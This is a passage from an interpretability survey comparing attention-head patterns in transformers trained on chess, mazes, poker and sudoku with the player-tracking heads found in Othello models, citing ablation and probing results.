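Position is a much poorer guide to which player is moving when the model reads ordinary chess notation one character at a time. The pawn move "e4" takes two characters, the knight move "Nf3" takes three, and a capture with check can take five, so a first-layer head can't tell the players apart just by counting characters.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that the first layer of a chess model contains very little information about the board. A sparse dictionary trained on that layer reconstructed the board with an F1 score of only 0.01, where 1 is perfect. Earlier work found that linear probes on chess models succeed with the labels "mine" and "yours" but not with "white" and "black", as in Othello. Chess models therefore also seem to separate the players, but later in the network.

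The weak first layer could have other causes, though. Ordinary notation usually leaves out the source square, so working out the board takes more steps. The researchers also measured the board at the full stop after each move number. White is always about to move at that point, so their score doesn't test how well the layer separates the two players.

### A single layer applied many times

*RePAIR* (Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram, 2026) trains a chess model with only one transformer layer to fill gaps in a sequence of up to 100 boards. An encoder turns each board into a vector, the transformer layer passes information between the boards, and a decoder turns the vectors back into boards. The layer has four heads, and attention can go both forwards and backwards in the game.

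Koller and colleagues printed the attention from one hidden board over 20 applications of the layer. In the first application, all of it went to neighbouring boards, and it then spread to boards the model had received. The attention maps also alternate from one board to the next. Koller and colleagues suggest the heads may be attending to one player in particular, but didn't test this.

The maps use a logarithmic colour scale, which makes small differences easy to see, and no score measures how strong the alternation is. The "one-layer" model also has only one layer of weights but applies it in 20 rounds. Each round can use the results of the previous one, so the model is effectively a deep network with the same weights in every layer.

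If the heads do follow one player, they could use the marker in each input board that shows whose move it is. They probably don't count positions, because the model's rotary position embeddings make a clean odd-even pattern hard to produce from position alone. The encoder seems to preserve the information about whose move it is: when Koller and colleagues plotted the boards of a game as a path, the path swung back and forth with each turn.

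### Chess from a single board

Other chess models receive a single position, with a token for each of the 64 squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe the heads of one such model, which has 15 layers of 32 heads and 243 million parameters. They report that most heads follow how a particular type of piece moves. For example, a knight head attends from a given square to the squares a knight's move away.

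These patterns hardly change from one position to another, and a head keeps its pattern even after the piece it follows has left the board. The first-layer stripes in Othello are similarly stable, but they correspond to who played each move, which is clear from the move order, while the chess patterns correspond to where a piece could go on the board.

A few heads do distinguish between the players. Monroe and Chalmers give these examples of heads that don't follow piece movement:

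| Layer | Head | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | the opponent's queen |
| 2 | 29 | squares of the same colour as the querying square |
| 11 | 2 | pieces that can move to the querying square |
| 15 | 14 | all the opponent's pieces, about equally |

The head that finds the opponent's queen can be in the first layer because the input already identifies each piece and its owner. Finding the pieces that can reach a square takes more computation, and Monroe and Chalmers found such heads in models of several sizes, always in the second half of the layers. They suggest that the head attending to all the opponent's pieces might help judge who has more material or how far the game has progressed. This head collects information about the opponent's current pieces, whereas a "yours" head in Othello collects information about placements.

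Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a later design that makes it easier to see what a head responds to. They flip the board so that the player about to move is always on the same side, which builds "mine" and "yours" into the input. Each attention score is then the sum of two parts,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d} + b_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the usual query and key, and $b_{ij}$ is a bias that a separate component computes from the whole board. In one example, the query comes from White's rook. The query-key part highlights important pieces, the bias highlights squares a rook's move away, and together they point to a black knight that White has pinned.

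To find out what each of the two parts generally contributes, Monroe and colleagues ran a model on 30,000 positions and measured the correlation between rows of its attention scores.

| Rows compared | Bias | Query-key part |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias depends mainly on the square, and the query-key part mainly on the position. The bias does adapt somewhat. In one head, it covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end. The correlations don't show which part has more influence on the final attention, because they ignore the size of the scores.

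The architecture probably encourages these geometric patterns. The 2026 design has a component for them, and the 2024 model has learned vectors for every pair of squares. Monroe and Chalmers trained small models with different positional schemes. One with ordinary positional embeddings predicted the best move 57.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for one with pairwise vectors. The researchers show attention maps only for the large model, so it isn't clear how readily piece-movement heads form with ordinary positional embeddings.

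### A head that carries knight moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested what individual heads do in the board-input network behind the chess engine Leela. They replaced activations and measured the effect. They describe one head that moves information from the target square of a good future move to the target square of the best current move, and piece-movement heads that help work out the consequences of future moves. So heads with a simple geometric pattern can be part of a longer calculation.

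Litman (2026), in *fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, looked for where knight forks originate in a small 8-layer Chessformer-type model. A fork is a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once, here the king and queen. Litman applied the output matrix after each step of the network and found that the fork's score jumped right after the sixth layer's attention in about 92% of cases, compared with 18% for the second-best move.

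Litman then removed the heads of that layer one at a time. Removing head 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, which cuts its odds about 19-fold relative to a move whose score stays the same. Removing any other head in the layer lowered the score by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork stopped being the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head was removed. In a later test on hundreds of forks, Litman found a similar average drop of 2.78.

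This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern alone, but it doesn't prove that the head detects forks. Every test position involved a knight move, and the head's bias matches the shape of a knight move almost exactly. When Litman removed the queen from the board, so that the same move gave only a check, the jump still came at that layer about 70% of the time. In early follow-up tests, the model also used the head for strong knight moves that weren't forks, but not for quiet knight moves in the opening or for forks by pawns. Litman suggests that the head may carry information about knight moves in general.

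Litman's comparisons keep the move the same and change one feature of the position. Similar comparisons would also suit Othello, because removing a head there removes the information it writes about both occupied squares and the players.

### Connections in a maze

Maze models have no players at all, yet some of their heads also divide the input into two alternating halves. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to find the path between two cells of a maze. The input first lists the maze's connections in random order, with four tokens for each:

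(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ;

The model then receives the start and the target and has to output the path. Spies and colleagues examined two 6-layer models, which they call Stan and Terry. Stan has eight heads per layer and learned positional embeddings, and it solved 96.6% of mazes. Terry has four heads per layer and rotary positional embeddings, and it solved 94.3%.

In the first layer, some heads gather information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. At a semicolon, they attend one or three tokens back, where the connection's two cells are. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads do this, as do all four of Terry's.

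Two of Stan's heads divide the cells between them in a checkerboard pattern. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise. In Spies and colleagues' numbering, head 3 attends mainly to even cells and head 7 to odd ones. Every connection joins an even cell to an odd one, because neighbouring cells always differ in parity, so the two heads together attend to both cells. A third, head 5, often attends to both and sometimes takes over from head 7. In the example, head 3 would attend one token back, to (1,3), and head 7 three tokens back, to (1,2). If the list gave the cells in the opposite order, the two heads would swap distances.

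Spies and colleagues traced this behaviour to two parts of the attention score. The positional embeddings direct attention from a semicolon to the tokens one and three steps back, and the tokens themselves determine which of those two cell tokens receives more attention. An Othello "mine or yours" head needs only the positional part.

The two splits therefore share little beyond the words "even" and "odd". Parity in the maze depends on a cell's position in the grid, so the same head prefers a given cell wherever it appears. In Othello it depends on a move's position in the sequence, and each move alternates between the mine heads and the yours heads as the game advances. Stan's split also produces no regular stripes along the list, because the order of the two cells varies.

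The Othello task also depends more on its split than the maze task does. A one-layer Othello model with perfectly even attention can't distinguish one player's moves from the other's. But a maze head that attended equally to both ends of a connection would lose nothing essential, since the connection is the same in either direction and the average of the two cell vectors still identifies the pair. Splitting the cells between heads may just make the signal stronger or easier to use. This fits the results for Terry, whose heads divide the cells much less clearly but which solves almost as many mazes.

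Terry also shows that rotary positions don't prevent useful position-based heads in the first layer. Terry's heads only have to look a few tokens back, and they can use the tokens themselves to exclude the arrow between the cells. An Othello head has to keep alternating across the whole game, and its tokens don't identify the player.

### From attention to the path

Spies and colleagues tested these heads more thoroughly than anyone has tested those of the one-layer Othello model. They trained a sparse dictionary on the activations after the first layer and found features for individual connections. They then replaced each head's output at the semicolon with its average from mazes without a given connection. In Stan, this weakened the connection's feature, and each head affected the part of the grid it attended to most. In Terry, the replacement also had effects, but they were harder to attribute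 to individual heads.

When the researchers switched on a feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, the models could also plan a route through that connection. For Stan, this worked in 35% of cases. Together, the tests link the heads to the features and the features to the output, but the researchers didn't measure how removing a head affects the path.

After about position 100, Stan's heads begin to attend five and seven tokens back, to the connection before the one just listed. This may be because the embeddings for those positions had less training. A fully connected 5-by-5 maze without loops has 24 connections, which take up 96 tokens, so only the larger training mazes used later positions. Models with learned position embeddings failed altogether on lists longer than those they had trained on.

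These first-layer heads would probably not form in a one-layer model. The information a head collects at a semicolon doesn't help predict the next connection, because the connections are listed in random order. It helps only when a later layer uses it to plan the path. Mine and yours heads, by contrast, can help predict the next move.

### Heads that follow the paths

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reports *adjacency heads* in a similar model. As the model writes out a path, an adjacency head attends to cells one step from the current cell along open corridors. The main example seems to be in the last of six layers. Across 200 mazes, it gave most of its attention to these connected cells and little to neighbouring cells on the other side of a wall.

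An adjacency head in a maze model resembles a piece-movement head in a chess model, since both attend to places one move away. A fixed pattern is enough for chess because a knight moves the same way in every game. Corridors change with every maze, so the adjacency head has to use the list of connections, which first-layer heads could have already processed.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a head that respects the maze's walls. They chose which heads to examine by measuring how directly each one's output raised the score of the correct next token. This measure is correlational, and they left ablations for later work. The model also performed poorly. Although it had trained on mazes without forks, only 54.3% of its paths on new 6-by-6 mazes of this kind stayed within the corridors. Probes found no clear representation of the maze in this model, although they did in a larger one.

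### Poker and sudoku

Poker would be a useful test because the players don't alternate strictly. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-size model on over two million simulated six-player hands. Players drop out when they fold, so the number of actions between one player's turns varies. But the notation names the player before every action, such as "p3 f" when player 3 folds, so a head could track a player by attending to that label instead of relying on parity.

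Kamel and colleagues don't report any attention patterns, so it isn't known whether such heads form. Their probes show that the activations contain information about the cards. A linear probe identified the type of hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a probe with an extra layer did so about 98% of the time. Another probe's estimates of a hand's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated values. Neither identifying a hand nor estimating its chance of winning depends on separating the players' histories, so these results don't indicate what the heads do.

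In an 8-layer transformer trained on the steps of a sudoku solver, linear probes could read perfectly which digits were already in each row, column and box. Probes for the digit in each cell were good but imperfect. This fits the idea that models organise information around what the rules require, since a legal digit is one that its row, column and box don't yet contain. Sudoku has no opponent, so the obvious counterpart of a mine head would be a head that collects all the placements in one row or box. No attention patterns for this model seem to be available yet, so for both games we can only compare what the activations contain.

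### Which differences matter

Across these models, the heads tend to supply relationships that the task needs but the input doesn't state directly.

| Input | Relationship the model has to find | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello moves | which moves belong to the same player | mine and yours | 1 to 8 |
| Tic-tac-toe moves | the same, but only once a win is possible | even attention, then one player's moves | 1 |
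| Chess moves, two tokens each | which tokens belong to the same player, and which are sources or destinations | big checkers, checkers, columns | 12 |
| A chessboard | where each piece could move | piece movement | 8 to 15 |
| A list of maze connections | which cells connect | connectivity, adjacency | 6 |

Regular stripes appear when players alternate at fixed intervals and the tokens don't identify the player. The patterns are geometric when the tokens stand for places with fixed relationships, as on a chessboard. When those relationships change between inputs, as in a maze, at least some heads have to respond to the tokens themselves. The same is true of the synthetic tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, because their one-layer model had to find the positions that determined each answer.

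These comparisons are poorly controlled. All but one of the chess and maze models with clearly described heads have at least six layers, so they can't show which patterns need only one layer. The exception, Koller and colleagues' chess model, applies its single layer repeatedly. The models range from about a million parameters in the smallest maze model to 243 million in the largest chess model. A model with 480 heads has more room for unusual ones, such as a head for the opponent's queen, than a model with eight. The training data range from random Othello moves to human chess games.

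Counts of heads are not comparable either. About 70% of the heads in the 8-layer OthelloGPT follow one player by Hazineh and colleagues' classification, compared with 14% in Davis and Sukthankar's chess model. But the two groups used different categories, and Davis and Sukthankar set aside heads that combine several patterns. The chess notation also requires heads to separate sources from destinations, as well as one player from the other.

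Small changes to the input of a one-layer Othello model would isolate the input's effect. One version could insert a blank token after every move. The players would then alternate with a period of four tokens, as in the chess model, and the stripes should spread out to match. Another version could use separate tokens for each player's move to the same square, such as "Black C4" and "White C4". Its heads could then follow a player without using position, and their stripes should shift correctly when the record leaves out a pass.
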